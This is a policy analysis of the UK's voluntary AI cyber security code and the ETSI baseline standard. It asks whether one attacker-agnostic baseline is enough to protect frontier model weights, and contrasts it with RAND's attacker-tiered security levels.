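# The UK AI Cyber Security Code and the ETSI Baseline Standard: One Baseline for All AI Systems and the Protection of Frontier Model Weights

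## What the UK code and the ETSI standard are

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), the Code for short, is a voluntary list of security measures for organisations that build or run AI systems. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published it on 31 January 2025 as the basis for an international standard. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) issued its own version as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. In December 2025, ETSI published the current version, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), as a European Standard numbered EN 304 223.

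Both documents set the same requirements for everyone, from a small firm with a customer-service chatbot to a company training one of the world's most capable models. Neither specifies which attackers the defences have to stop. This probably matters little for the small firm, but a well-funded thief might go to great lengths to copy the other company's model, and it is much less clear that the same requirements are enough to protect it.

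### Some basic terms

The part of an AI system worth copying is the model weights. These are the numbers, often many billions of them, that make up most of a trained model, and training adjusts them until the model produces useful outputs. The weights are stored in files like any other data, so anyone who copies the files and has suitable computers can run the model without the developer's usage limits and monitoring. Exfiltration means moving stolen data out of the owner's systems. A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable models of its time.

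A baseline is a minimum set of security measures expected of everyone it covers. The UK already had one for ordinary computing, called Cyber Essentials. This government-backed scheme certifies that an organisation has taken the minimum steps against the most common cyber attacks.

Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system, by what routes and with what effect. The Code's glossary defines it more narrowly, as a process to "identify and address potential security threats to a system" during design and development, and does not mention who the attackers are. An attacker tier is a class of attackers grouped by skill, money, time and access. Hobbyists with downloaded tools, professional criminal gangs and state intelligence services belong to different tiers, and defences that stop a hobbyist may barely slow an intelligence service. The Code and the ETSI standard are attacker-agnostic,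 meaning that their requirements do not specify which tier of attacker a system should withstand. Both name types of attack, such as data poisoning (planting malicious examples in the training data) and model inversion (inferring private training data from a model's outputs), but not types of attacker.

### From guidelines to European Standard

The text is based on guidelines that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published on 27 November 2023, a few weeks after the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The NCSC wrote them with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and agencies from 18 countries, including the UK, endorsed them. According to the NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, they were meant for developers of "any systems that use AI", whether built from scratch or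 on top of someone else's tools. Their four parts covered secure design, secure development, secure deployment, and secure operation and maintenance. The guidelines therefore already had the wide scope and most of the structure of the later text.

DSIT turned this advice into a draft code with numbered requirements and put it out for comment from 15 May to 9 August 2024. The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* proposed a voluntary code for the UK and then a global standard built on it. The stated scope was "all AI technologies, including frontier AI". DSIT published commissioned research alongside the draft, including a risk assessment of the AI lifecycle and a survey of 350 UK organisations.

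The consultation received 123 responses, about two thirds of them from organisations, including some trade bodies answering for many members. The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports that 80% of the 116 who answered the question backed the two-step plan and 11% opposed it. Support for the 12 draft principles ranged from 83% to 90%. Respondents chose whether to reply, and their answers show that the plan had little organised opposition, not that the requirements would work. Some opponents thought a new standard was unnecessary, while others wanted the government to make the requirements mandatory at once. DSIT acknowledged the calls for a mandatory code but kept it voluntary, citing the support for its own plan.

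Respondents were much less sure that the actions in the draft were detailed enough to improve security, with 45% saying yes, 32% saying no and 23% saying they did not know. DSIT described the 45% as a majority, though it is only the largest group. It declined to add sub-provisions because it "did not want to make it prescriptive". Instead, it commissioned a separate implementation guide, aimed particularly at small and medium-sized firms. This guide later became ETSI's guidance document TR 104 128.

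In response to the consultation, DSIT added a thirteenth principle, on what happens to data and models at the end of their life. It also widened the definition of a developer to include those who adapt existing models, and renamed "data controllers" as "data custodians" because "data controller" already has a fixed meaning in data protection law.

DSIT gave three reasons for choosing ETSI over other standards bodies: industry has a key role there, the standards are free, and the process is usually fast. ETSI's committee on Securing Artificial Intelligence completed TS 104 223 on 15 April 2025, less than eleven weeks after the Code came out. Turning the specification into a European Standard took longer because national standards organisations had to vote on it. The approval procedure ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and ETSI adopted EN 304 223 on the last day. ETSI (2026) didn't announce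 it until 14 January 2026, so some news reports date the standard to that month.

The adoption of EN 304 223 gave Europe's national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it as a national standard and to withdraw any national standard that conflicted with it. Estonia's edition took effect on 31 December 2025, and Slovenia's came out on 6 January 2026.

### Phases, principles and provisions

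The Code and the ETSI standard cover an AI system's lifecycle from initial planning to disposal. Each groups 13 principles into five lifecycle phases, with 72 numbered provisions under the principles. Each provision is a single requirement, marked by "shall", or a recommendation, marked by "should". In the ETSI standard, 49 provisions contain "shall" and 23 contain only "should".

| Phase | Principles | Provisions | With "shall" | Only "should" |
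|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1–4: staff awareness, design, threats and risks, human responsibility | 26 | 18 | 8 |
| Secure development | 5–9: assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | 31 | 22 | 9 |
| Secure deployment | 10: communication with users | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 11–12: updates, monitoring | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Secure end of life | 13: disposal of data and models | 2 | 2 | 0 |

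The recommendations are concentrated under a few principles. All six provisions on the supply chain are requirements. Of the four on monitoring a running system, only the one on keeping logs is a requirement, while analysing the logs is a recommendation. An organisation could therefore log a break-in, never analyse the log, and still meet every "shall" under that principle.

Most provisions are a sentence or two long and describe an outcome or a process, not a technique. Under Principle 2, Developers and System Operators shall build systems that can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", unexpected inputs and system failures. Under Principle 5, they shall "maintain a comprehensive inventory of their assets". Under Principle 9, they "should use independent security testers with technical skills relevant to their AI systems". The wording of Principle 2 does not specify which adversarial attacks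 a system must withstand, so the requirement could be modest if it covers only common attacks, or enormous if it covers any attack by anybody.

The European Standard keeps all 72 of the Code's provisions, in the same order and almost unchanged. ETSI replaced "may" with "can" in places, added some cross-references, fixed a garbled sentence about disposal and dropped the word "UK" before "consumers". The European Standard's definition of end-users still refers to what "the voluntary Code" expects of others.

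ETSI made the larger change between its two versions. The first, the April 2025 specification *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, listed 21 outside documents as necessary for applying it. They included ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. In the second, EN 304 223, ETSI moved all 21 to a list of background reading and stated that conformance does not require them, so an organisation can now meet the standard using the 72 provisions alone.

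Only the numbering is likely to confuse a reader who compares the two documents. The Code numbers provisions by principle, so provision 5.4.2 belongs to Principle 5. The European Standard, EN 304 223, numbers them by clause, so the same provision, the only one to mention model weights, becomes 5.2.1-4.2. EN 304 223 also has a clause 5.4.2, but that clause is Principle 12, on monitoring.

### Who has to do what

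Each provision applies to one or more named roles, and three of these roles have nearly all the duties. A Developer is any business or individual that creates or adapts an AI model or system. A System Operator deploys a model or system within its own infrastructure, or does so for others under contract. A Data Custodian controls who may use the data that a system depends on and keeps that data intact. The documents also define end-users and "affected entities", mostly as people to inform and protect, although end-users share the duty to protect sensitive data from unauthorised access.

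A shop that puts a chatbot bought from a supplier on its website is mainly a System Operator. It has to keep logs, test the system before launch, and tell customers how the system uses their data. A frontier developer usually holds all three main roles, since it trains the model, runs it on infrastructure it controls or rents, and decides what goes into the training data. The Code states that an organisation that creates a model and also deploys it in-house is both Developer and System Operator.

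Some provisions are therefore much weaker when the same company is both Developer and System Operator. For example, one provision requires Developers to tell System Operators about security threats they cannot resolve, so that the System Operators can include them in their own threat modelling. This is a safeguard when the two are separate companies, but within one company it may amount to an email between teams. The provision still protects outside customers who build the company's model into their own products, because they are System Operators too.

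The code and the standard cover all AI systems, including those built on deep neural networks, such as generative AI, regardless of size, sector or capability. They apply to both proprietary and open-source models, though both documents describe some of the Developer provisions as "less applicable" to open-source ones. DSIT wanted this wide scope because it considers security necessary for every type of AI.

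There are two exceptions. The first is for academics who create and test AI systems only for research and will not deploy them. A company's unreleased model does not obviously qualify, since the company is not an academic and generally intends to deploy something eventually. However, ETSI describes its standard as "developed for systems intended for real-world deployments", so a firm could try to argue that the standard does not cover an internal research model. This uncertainty matters for protecting weights, because they can be stolen as easily before release as after. The second exception appears only in the Code, where DSIT notes that vendors who sell models or components without developing or deploying them are probably out of scope.

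The two documents cover only cyber security risks to AI systems. DSIT left other parts of government to deal with harm that a model might do, including its use in attacks on others. It also intended the Code as an addendum to its code of practice for software vendors, and expected organisations to follow both that code and its Cyber Governance Code. Some ordinary security measures may therefore be missing from the 72 provisions because DSIT had put them elsewhere.

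### Legal standing

The Code is voluntary in the UK, so no regulator fines a company for ignoring it, and its "shall" indicates a requirement only for those who choose to follow it. A European Standard is not law by itself either. National standards bodies, not companies that build AI, must adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw conflicting standards.

Standards of this kind can become binding when a law, regulator or contract requires them. In Australia, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*, makers of internet-connected consumer devices have had to meet rules based on EN 303 645, an earlier ETSI standard, since 4 March 2026. The UK introduced a voluntary code for connected devices in 2018 and later set enforceable requirements under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act. The AI Code could also become binding through legislation. Contracts can make it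 binding sooner, and one provision of the Code encourages this, since Developers and System Operators who work with an outside provider should ensure that the provider follows the Code too.

The EU's AI Act would be the obvious law to give EN 304 223 a formal role. Under the Act, if the European Commission cites a "harmonised standard" in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. EN 304 223 does not appear to have this status. ETSI lists the Act only as background reading and uses it to explain that Developers can be "providers" under the Act and System Operators can be "deployers". The catalogue of Estonia's standards body, in its entry for EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under related directives or regulations. A company might well cite the standard as evidence of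 good practice, but it would get no automatic legal credit.

The government has promised more than once to keep the Code in step with ETSI. On the publication page for its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), it said it would update the Code and its guide "to mirror the future ETSI global standard". In January 2026 the technology trade association techUK, in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, expected this to happen soon and reported that DSIT was now promoting EN 304 223 itself to industry. On 19 May 2026 the publication page still showed no update since 31 January 2025, though a revision later in the year is still possible. The provisions are nearly identical, so the delay has made little practical difference, but it leaves UK organisations with two numbering systems.

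There is no sign of a second edition of EN 304 223 either. ETSI's committee has moved on to related documents, including TS 104 216, a method for conformance assessment, or checking whether an organisation meets the provisions. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) reports that in June 2026 ETSI published TS 104 033, which covers the computing platforms that host AI. It is much more concrete than the baseline. For instance, it bans remote access to root-level accounts and requires isolation between customers who share the same AI chips. But it is a separate specification and does not change EN 304 223.

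In the autumn of 2026 ministers proposed legislation on AI security, but not to give the Code legal force. On 12 October the government announced AI security measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). They included possible additions to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords, such as the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained "no obligation on AI developers". A week later the government tabled an amendment to the Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and secondary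 legislation and consultation will follow.

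## The case for one baseline for every AI system

DSIT's published reasons for applying one list to every AI system are brief. Besides the general point that every type of AI needs security, it gave two reasons in the UK government's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*. In the draft code, it wrote that much of an AI system's complexity lies outside the model and that the system depends heavily on data. In an annex on its commissioned research, it wrote that vulnerabilities and threats are "broadly similar" across AI technologies.

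The ETSI standard largely inherits this reasoning. In slides on ETSI's AI security work, Scott Cadzow described TS 104 223 as based on the UK's public consultation. The NCSC's earlier guidelines had the same wide scope.

### The reasons DSIT gave

The point about complexity outside the model is the most useful of these because it explains why a small firm and a frontier developer have so much in common. A shop's chatbot relies on a supplier's model, but also on a database of orders, written instructions, software that connects everything, staff accounts and a rented server. A thief with a stolen staff password can reach the orders whatever the size of the model. A frontier developer has the same kinds of parts around its model, only more of them. Edward Austin, lead author of a review that DSIT invited Lancaster University to carry out, made a similar point in the university's *Lancaster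 researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research*, saying that the cyber security of AI "goes beyond the models themselves".

DSIT's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), a risk assessment by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University, gives a good example. In December 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python code under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI. For about five days, anyone who installed PyTorch's pre-release version on Linux, whether a student or a large laboratory, could get the malicious package instead of the real component, and it exposed confidential data from their computers.

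DSIT's aims also suited a wide scope. It expected baseline requirements to "help reduce the number of cyber attacks", and persuading thousands of firms to take a few simple steps probably prevents more attacks than persuading one company to take extreme ones.

DSIT also wanted to help buyers. In its *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), 39% of businesses said they did not expect AI companies to build in any particular security features, and another 33% were unsure. With a common list, these buyers can ask for specific features and certification firms can test for them. DSIT hoped that suppliers would then compete on security.

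Existing advice was consistent enough to make a common list plausible. Peter Garraghan of Mindgard, an AI security company, reviewed 67 sources for DSIT and extracted 45 distinct recommendations. The UK government said that recommendations from industry and from other governments overlapped. DSIT listed the supporting sources beside most of the draft principles.

### Reasons a reader has to infer

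DSIT did not make some of the better arguments for a single baseline in the Call for Views. One is that basic measures matter just as much against skilled attackers. An intelligence service that finds an unpatched server has no reason to use a secret and expensive technique to get in. A frontier developer therefore needs every measure that a small firm needs, and a separate list for frontier developers would have to repeat them all.

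A single baseline also avoids having to decide who counts as a frontier developer. The Call for Views defined frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". That threshold shifts every time a company releases a better model. If some requirements applied only above it, companies near the threshold would have a reason to argue about whether they met it, and DSIT would have to keep updating it.

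Small firms are also poorly equipped to judge who might attack them. Of the 350 businesses in the survey, 136 had fewer than ten employees. A firm of that size can follow an instruction to keep an inventory or test a system before launch, but it has no intelligence staff to work out whether a criminal gang is interested in it. If DSIT asked such a firm to choose an attacker tier, the firm might well choose the one that was cheapest to meet.

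Naming no attackers may also have had a diplomatic purpose, because it gave the national standards organisations that voted on EN 304 223 less to disagree about. This is a guess, since neither DSIT nor ETSI has given it as a reason.

These arguments support giving everyone the same minimum, but none shows that this minimum is enough for everyone, and DSIT did not claim that it was. It presented the Code as one of a modular set of codes. By the time it published the final version, the government had promised separate binding rules for the few companies with the most powerful models.

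### What the commissioned research found

The claim that vulnerabilities are broadly similar relies mainly on the risk assessment. Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University did two literature reviews, one of government and industry reports and one of peer-reviewed academic work, with a cut-off date of 10 February 2024. They identified 72 risk assessments and 28 other publications.

They also invited 17 organisations to be interviewed, but only seven interviews went ahead. Five were with clients of Grant Thornton, including a bank, a newspaper and a pension fund manager, and two were with outside experts. The bank was the only client that had gone beyond standard tools such as ChatGPT. None of the interviewees worked for a frontier developer.

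The researchers listed 32 vulnerabilities by lifecycle phase and marked whether each one arises only because a system contains AI, would exist in software anyway, or can come from either.

| Phase | AI only | Software only | Either | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| Development | 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Deployment | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Maintenance | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| All phases | 11 | 6 | 15 | 32 |

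About two thirds of the vulnerabilities (21 of 32) can therefore occur without any AI. They include weak passwords, late security patches and badly configured cloud storage. The true share may be higher, because the researchers marked insider threats as "AI only" even though any company can have a dishonest employee. This is good evidence for DSIT's view that a lot of AI security is ordinary security.

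The list is weaker evidence that different AI technologies have similar vulnerabilities. The researchers sorted it by phase and origin, and did not compare a chatbot with an image classifier, or a small model with a frontier one. Many of the weaknesses probably occur in all of these systems, but this is an inference from how general the list is.

The researchers also chose not to rank the vulnerabilities, because they thought a ranking would be subjective and found no earlier work to support one. Readers therefore cannot tell from the list which weaknesses matter most, or for whom. For example, the list does not show whether "model stealing", which includes extracting a trained model's weights, is more serious than poor error handling.

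The survey provides evidence about a different group, the businesses that use AI. IFF Research, a market research company, called 10,924 businesses in January and February 2024 and completed 350 interviews, a response rate of 3%. Of the 239 firms already using AI, 47% had no security practices specifically for it and 13% were unsure. In the foreword to the Call for Views, the minister, Viscount Camrose, presented the 47% as true of AI-using organisations in general. However, DSIT warns in its survey report that the results do not represent the business population, because the survey deliberately over-represented medium-sized and large firms and the answers were not weighted.

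A firm in the 47% may still have had some defences. Across the whole survey, 72% of businesses had a formal policy on cyber security risks, and some of them may have thought it already covered AI. Among firms without AI-specific practices or plans for them, 14% said they did not use AI for anything sensitive. Most of these businesses used AI built by others, usually as ready-made software, and ChatGPT was the most common product. The survey is a reasonable argument for telling such firms what to do, but it contains nothing about how well frontier developers protect themselves.

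### Similar weaknesses, different attackers

Even if DSIT is right that the vulnerabilities are similar everywhere, the attackers may not be. How much effort an attacker will make depends mostly on what the system protects.

Three of the cases in DSIT's risk assessment involve people fooling face recognition:

- Testers from MITRE, a US research organisation, used physical disguises or similar changes to make a commercial service misidentify a face. Their purpose was to find the weakness.
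- One man used stolen identities and photographs of himself in wigs to pass a US identity check. He submitted at least 180 false unemployment claims and received at least $3.4 million.
- Two people in China hijacked a camera feed to get past the face check at a Shanghai tax office. They issued false invoices in a scheme that began in 2018 and brought in $77 million.

The weakness was much the same each time, but the attackers' motives and persistence differed. The two frauds paid enough to justify months or years of work, and very few people would go to that trouble to get into a shop's chatbot.

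Someone scanning the internet for open storage folders may find one belonging to a small firm, but can move on to another once the firm closes it. A thief who wants the weights of a particular frontier model can't switch to another target, and may try a supplier or a member of staff instead. Similar vulnerabilities are therefore a good reason to put the same headings on everyone's list, such as access control, testing and monitoring, but they are a poor guide to how strong the measures under each heading must be.

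DSIT's research could not have shown who would target frontier model weights. The assessment lists 22 attacks, though its summary counts 23. Researchers or security testers carried out 17 of them. The other five were the two frauds, the malicious PyTorch package, the attack in which a group of internet users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to be abusive, and the one in which an unknown party fed altered samples to a malware-sharing service. No state attacker appears on the list, although the attackers in two of these five cases remain unidentified.

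None of the 22 cases involves an intruder copying the weights of a large model. The closest is from 2019, when researchers at Brown University built their own version of OpenAI's GPT-2 before OpenAI had released the full model. They did this without stealing anything, using published information and open-source material.

A defender of the baseline could reply that the real attacks on the list were mostly simple. Using wigs or copying a package name doesn't take the skills of an elite intelligence service, and basic precautions might have stopped both attacks. That argument is reasonable for the attacks researchers knew of in early 2024, but five cases are too few to predict how a determined thief would behave, especially when none of the attackers was trying to take anything like frontier weights.

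### What the consultation changed

The draft code came closer than the final one to requiring Developers to identify their likely attackers. Draft provision 3.1.2 required them to list in a document "adversarial motivations" and the possible attack routes that matched them. For a frontier developer, this could have meant writing down that a rival company or a foreign state might want its weights, and working out how each might get them.

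DSIT removed the provision. Its *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025) explains that DSIT moved the content to the implementation guide so that the Code was "not too prescriptive". The guide is advice, so a developer can now meet every requirement in the Code without writing the list.

This reason is not very convincing for provision 3.1.2 in particular. The provision did not tell developers which attackers to include, what format to use or what to do about the results. A florist with its own chatbot might have needed only half a page to meet it. On the other hand, keeping the provision would not have turned the Code into a standard that sets defences according to the attacker. A developer could have named an intelligence service as a possible attacker and still chosen defences that would not stop one.

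Not many respondents seem to have asked for the change. Of the 106 who answered the question on Principle 3, which contained the provision, 84% supported including the principle and 9% did not. Their most common suggestion was to add new provisions. Fewer than 15% proposed changes to specific existing provisions, and 3.1.2 was one of seven that DSIT named. DSIT did not report what they wanted to change about 3.1.2.

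The draft had also required organisations to review their security awareness material at least every six months, but DSIT removed all such time periods. The case for this change is easier to see, since six months may be too long for a company whose systems change weekly and needlessly short for one whose systems hardly change.

The draft also recommended red teaming, in which testers attack a system as a real adversary might. Some respondents considered the testing provisions too detailed, and DSIT pointed out that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming. It replaced the provisions with a requirement for security testing and a recommendation to use independent testers. The change removed no firm requirement, but it leaves more room for tests that look for well-known faults without imitating a capable attacker.

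DSIT's changes made some general duties firmer but made the text less specific about adversaries and how to test against them. DSIT turned two recommendations into requirements, one to apply controls to identified risks and the other to release cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that let a user check whether a model or component is authentic. It also added a provision that mentions model weights.

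The 80% support for DSIT's overall plan also does not necessarily show support for a single baseline, because none of the consultation's 28 questions asked whether a chatbot and a frontier model should have the same requirements. Someone who wanted stricter rules for frontier developers could still have answered yes to the plan.

Respondents had their clearest chance to raise the issue in Question 27, which asked about additional cyber security risks to AI, "such as those linked to Frontier AI". Of the 99 who answered, 46% said there were such risks and 53% said there were not. Risks associated with frontier AI were part of a frequently cited theme in the 43 detailed answers. DSIT used that label for themes raised by at least 15% of respondents.

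DSIT replied that it had used the answers to help write a new introduction on the distinct risks to AI, and in workshops with the NCSC. It said its risk assessment had already covered many of the risks and that quite a few others were out of scope. It did not mention frontier AI or explain whether any of these risks call for stronger defences. DSIT may have dealt with this in the workshops, but its published reply gives no reason to think that frontier developers face the same threats as everyone else.

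### The alternatives DSIT considered

If DSIT had rejected a code with several levels, the reasons should be in Annex E of the Call for Views. The annex describes the other interventions DSIT considered and the criteria it used to judge them. These criteria included costs and benefits, effectiveness, ease of implementation, consistency with other countries' approaches, and effects on competition and innovation.

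There are seven alternatives in the UK government's list:

| Alternative | DSIT's response |
|---|---|
| Extra guidance for businesses | Asked respondents whether they needed it |
| Regulation of the security requirements | Wanted more evidence and international agreement first |
| A certification scheme | Thought industry should lead it, once there was international support for the requirements |
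| A form for developers to complete for customers | Dropped it because of the burden and possible legal liability |
| More guidance for AI developers | Preferred a code with specific actions for each role |
| Guidance for consumers | Did not want to put the burden on consumers first |
| An awareness campaign | Thought a code would change behaviour more effectively |

DSIT considered writing guidance for a single phase of the lifecycle, but decided against it because the risk assessment had found risks in every phase. It didn't discuss dividing the requirements by attacker tier, the value of the model or the harm that a theft could cause. The annex comes closest in a remark, under regulation, that the most powerful systems would need some binding measures in future.

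So the annex contains no argument against a tiered code, though DSIT's criteria suggest what one might have been. A code with several levels would cost more to write and explain, might discourage a growing company from moving into a stricter level, and could be harder to agree internationally. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about cost, 62% expected financial or other effects from implementing even the baseline. Very few gave figures, so nobody could use the consultation to estimate how much a stricter level would add to the cost.

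Respondents do not appear to have pressed for a tiered code either, judging by DSIT's summary. Of the 98 who answered, 64% agreed with DSIT's analysis of the alternatives and 20% disagreed. When DSIT asked whether it had missed any options, 48% of 101 said yes. The main themes in their suggestions were investment in skills, certification, research funding, government purchasing, better coordination and the guide that DSIT later published. None of these involved attacker tiers, though a few respondents may have proposed them, since DSIT grouped varied answers into broad themes.

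### The precedent of connected devices

DSIT had good reason to think one baseline could work, because the UK's 2018 code for consumer "internet of things" devices had already led to one. According to ETSI's *Consumer IoT Security*, ETSI's cyber security committee released the first globally applicable standard for these devices in 2019. The European Standard, ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2020), or EN 303 645, followed in June 2020. The AI code later developed in the same way, from a voluntary UK document into a European Standard.

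The earlier standard also covers very different products. *Consumer IoT*, from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), attributes this range to the standard's "generic character" and gives a smart watch and a smart washing machine as examples. This variety causes little difficulty because many attacks do not depend on what the device is for. An attacker who takes over thousands of devices can use them together to attack someone else's network, and a washing machine may be as useful for this as a watch. If most manufacturers remove the easiest ways in, the attacker has fewer devices to use.

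ETSI says on its page about the device standard that the baseline is designed to prevent "large-scale, prevalent attacks" of a kind that experts see every day. A manufacturer or a buyer can therefore tell roughly what the standard is for, and someone worried about an intelligence service listening through a particular watch would know to look for something stronger.

The requirements in EN 304 223 do not specify an attacker and have no such limit. *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* (SecurityWorldMarket, 2026) reports that ETSI announced the standard as a framework to protect AI systems from "growing and increasingly sophisticated cyber threats". A reader could easily take this to include the most capable attackers, but none of the 72 provisions commits a developer to stopping them.

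The comparison with devices also fails for the most valuable AI systems. The AI standard covers many systems that are no more attractive to attackers than a washing machine, but it also covers frontier models, whose weights a government might spend years trying to copy. The precedent supports using a common baseline against widespread attacks on ordinary systems, but not relying on it to protect an unusually valuable target.

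ETSI could leave all 72 provisions as they are and state, as it does for connected devices, what kind of attack the baseline is meant to prevent. This would add no work for small firms, and a frontier developer could no longer cite the standard as evidence that its weights were safe from a foreign intelligence service.

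## The case for requirements defined by the attacker

The opposite approach is to decide first which attackers a system must withstand, and then work out which measures would stop them. The idea is older than modern AI, and schemes such as the Common Criteria for security products use it. The main statement of this approach for frontier models is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and five colleagues, from the US public policy research organisation RAND.

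The RAND report's scope is much narrower than the Code's. The report covers only the theft of frontier model weights, and only where a theft would matter, for example because the model could endanger the public. It leaves out poisoned training data, misuse of a model through its normal interface and attacks that stop a model from working. RAND chose weights partly because they are valuable and partly because guarding them is feasible, since nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers the way an engineer can remember a model's design.

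RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six government officials specialising in information security. These interviews are the main basis for its recommendations, although the experts often disagreed.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND's method starts by sorting hacking operations into five "operational capacity" classes, OC1 to OC5, based on the attackers' skill, numbers, time and money, and the tools and access they already have. RAND classifies operations rather than organisations because one intelligence service may put far more effort into some targets than others.

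| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | Existing tools and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, no access to the target |
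| OC4: standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, spying and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

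OC3 also includes insiders, such as a senior researcher with a grudge. They have much less money and hacking skill than a criminal gang, but they already have access to sensitive systems. RAND grouped them with the gangs because a strong defence against either needs a similar investment, though some of the measures differ.

Each class can do everything the classes below it can. RAND estimates that the top states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations they care about most.

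### From attackers to defences

*Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways to steal weights, or "attack vectors", in nine categories. Some are familiar, such as breaking into software that nobody has updated. Others have little to do with computers, such as bribery, extortion and armed break-ins.

A route usually needed evidence of successful use in a real attack to get onto the list. The list also includes routes that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, and a few that several experts knew from undisclosed attacks.

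Experts then estimated how likely a single operation in each class would be to succeed by each route. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. An operation succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if it doesn't steal them. The assumed target is an average technology company whose only defences are widely available ones and any specific defence the route is meant to defeat. Experts were shown the draft scores, asked to correct them and invited to discuss them in workshops.

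The table gives six of the routes. Its last two rows count the scores across all 38.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking software that nobody has updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a flaw unknown to the software's maker | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting a spy hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
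| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| *Number of routes scoring above 1* | 10 | 15 | 29 | 37 | 38 |
| *Number of routes scoring 5* | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 20 |

RAND treats an attack route as feasible for a class of attacker if it scores above 1 for that class, and places measures against the route in the security level for the weakest class that can use it. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC2 and 4 for OC3, and a programme for detecting insider threats first appears at RAND SL3. Getting a spy hired becomes feasible at OC4, and RAND SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity.

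Nine of the 38 routes score 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, although RAND's text gives the number as eight. A company could reasonably ignore these routes if it were worried only about criminals and its own staff, but not if it were worried about a state. The Code and the ETSI standard have no way to make this distinction.

The lists of measures were revised with experts over several rounds, partly to add backup defences in case others fail, so the levels do not follow automatically from the scores.

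### The five security levels

Each RAND level includes all the measures from the levels below it. These are some of the main additions:

| Level | Attackers it is for | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|
| RAND SL1 | OC1 | Access controls and logs, multifactor authentication, regular software updates, basic staff training |
| RAND SL2 | OC2 | Weights kept only on servers, central management of encryption keys, monitoring of copies, guarded data centres, mandatory external security reviews |
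| RAND SL3 | OC3 | Central weight storage, access only through software that makes copying harder, approval by several people for sensitive actions, insider threat programme, attack tests by an elite outside team, two independent security layers |
| RAND SL4 | OC4 | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, vetting of investors, four independent security layers |
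| RAND SL5 | OC5 | A completely isolated network for stored weights, supervised access for everyone, strict limits on suppliers, protection equivalent to that for top secret intelligence, eight independent security layers |

The hardware limit on outbound bandwidth at RAND SL4 works because model weights are large. If a model takes up two terabytes and the only link out carries one megabyte a second, copying it takes about 23 days. An intruder who controls the software still cannot make the link faster, so the security team has more time to notice. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously disrupt legitimate work.

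Ordinary encryption protects stored model weights, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data while a processor is working on it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a good next step, though it was not ready for routine use in mid-2024.

RAND was more cautious about its highest level. It defined RAND SL1 to SL4 as describing systems that "can likely thwart" the matching attackers, but RAND SL5 as describing one that "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most OC5 operations. In 2024 it considered RAND SL5 impossible to achieve at the time, and expected companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

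### Why the attacker comes first

A developer cannot undo the theft of model weights. A company that loses its customers' passwords can make them choose new ones, but someone who has copied a model can keep it and give it to others. RAND cites news reports of leaks at the AI developers Mistral and Meta as at least one and arguably two cases in which a leading model of its time leaked irreversibly. No public evidence links either leak to a foreign intelligence service, so these cases do not show that states are already stealing weights.

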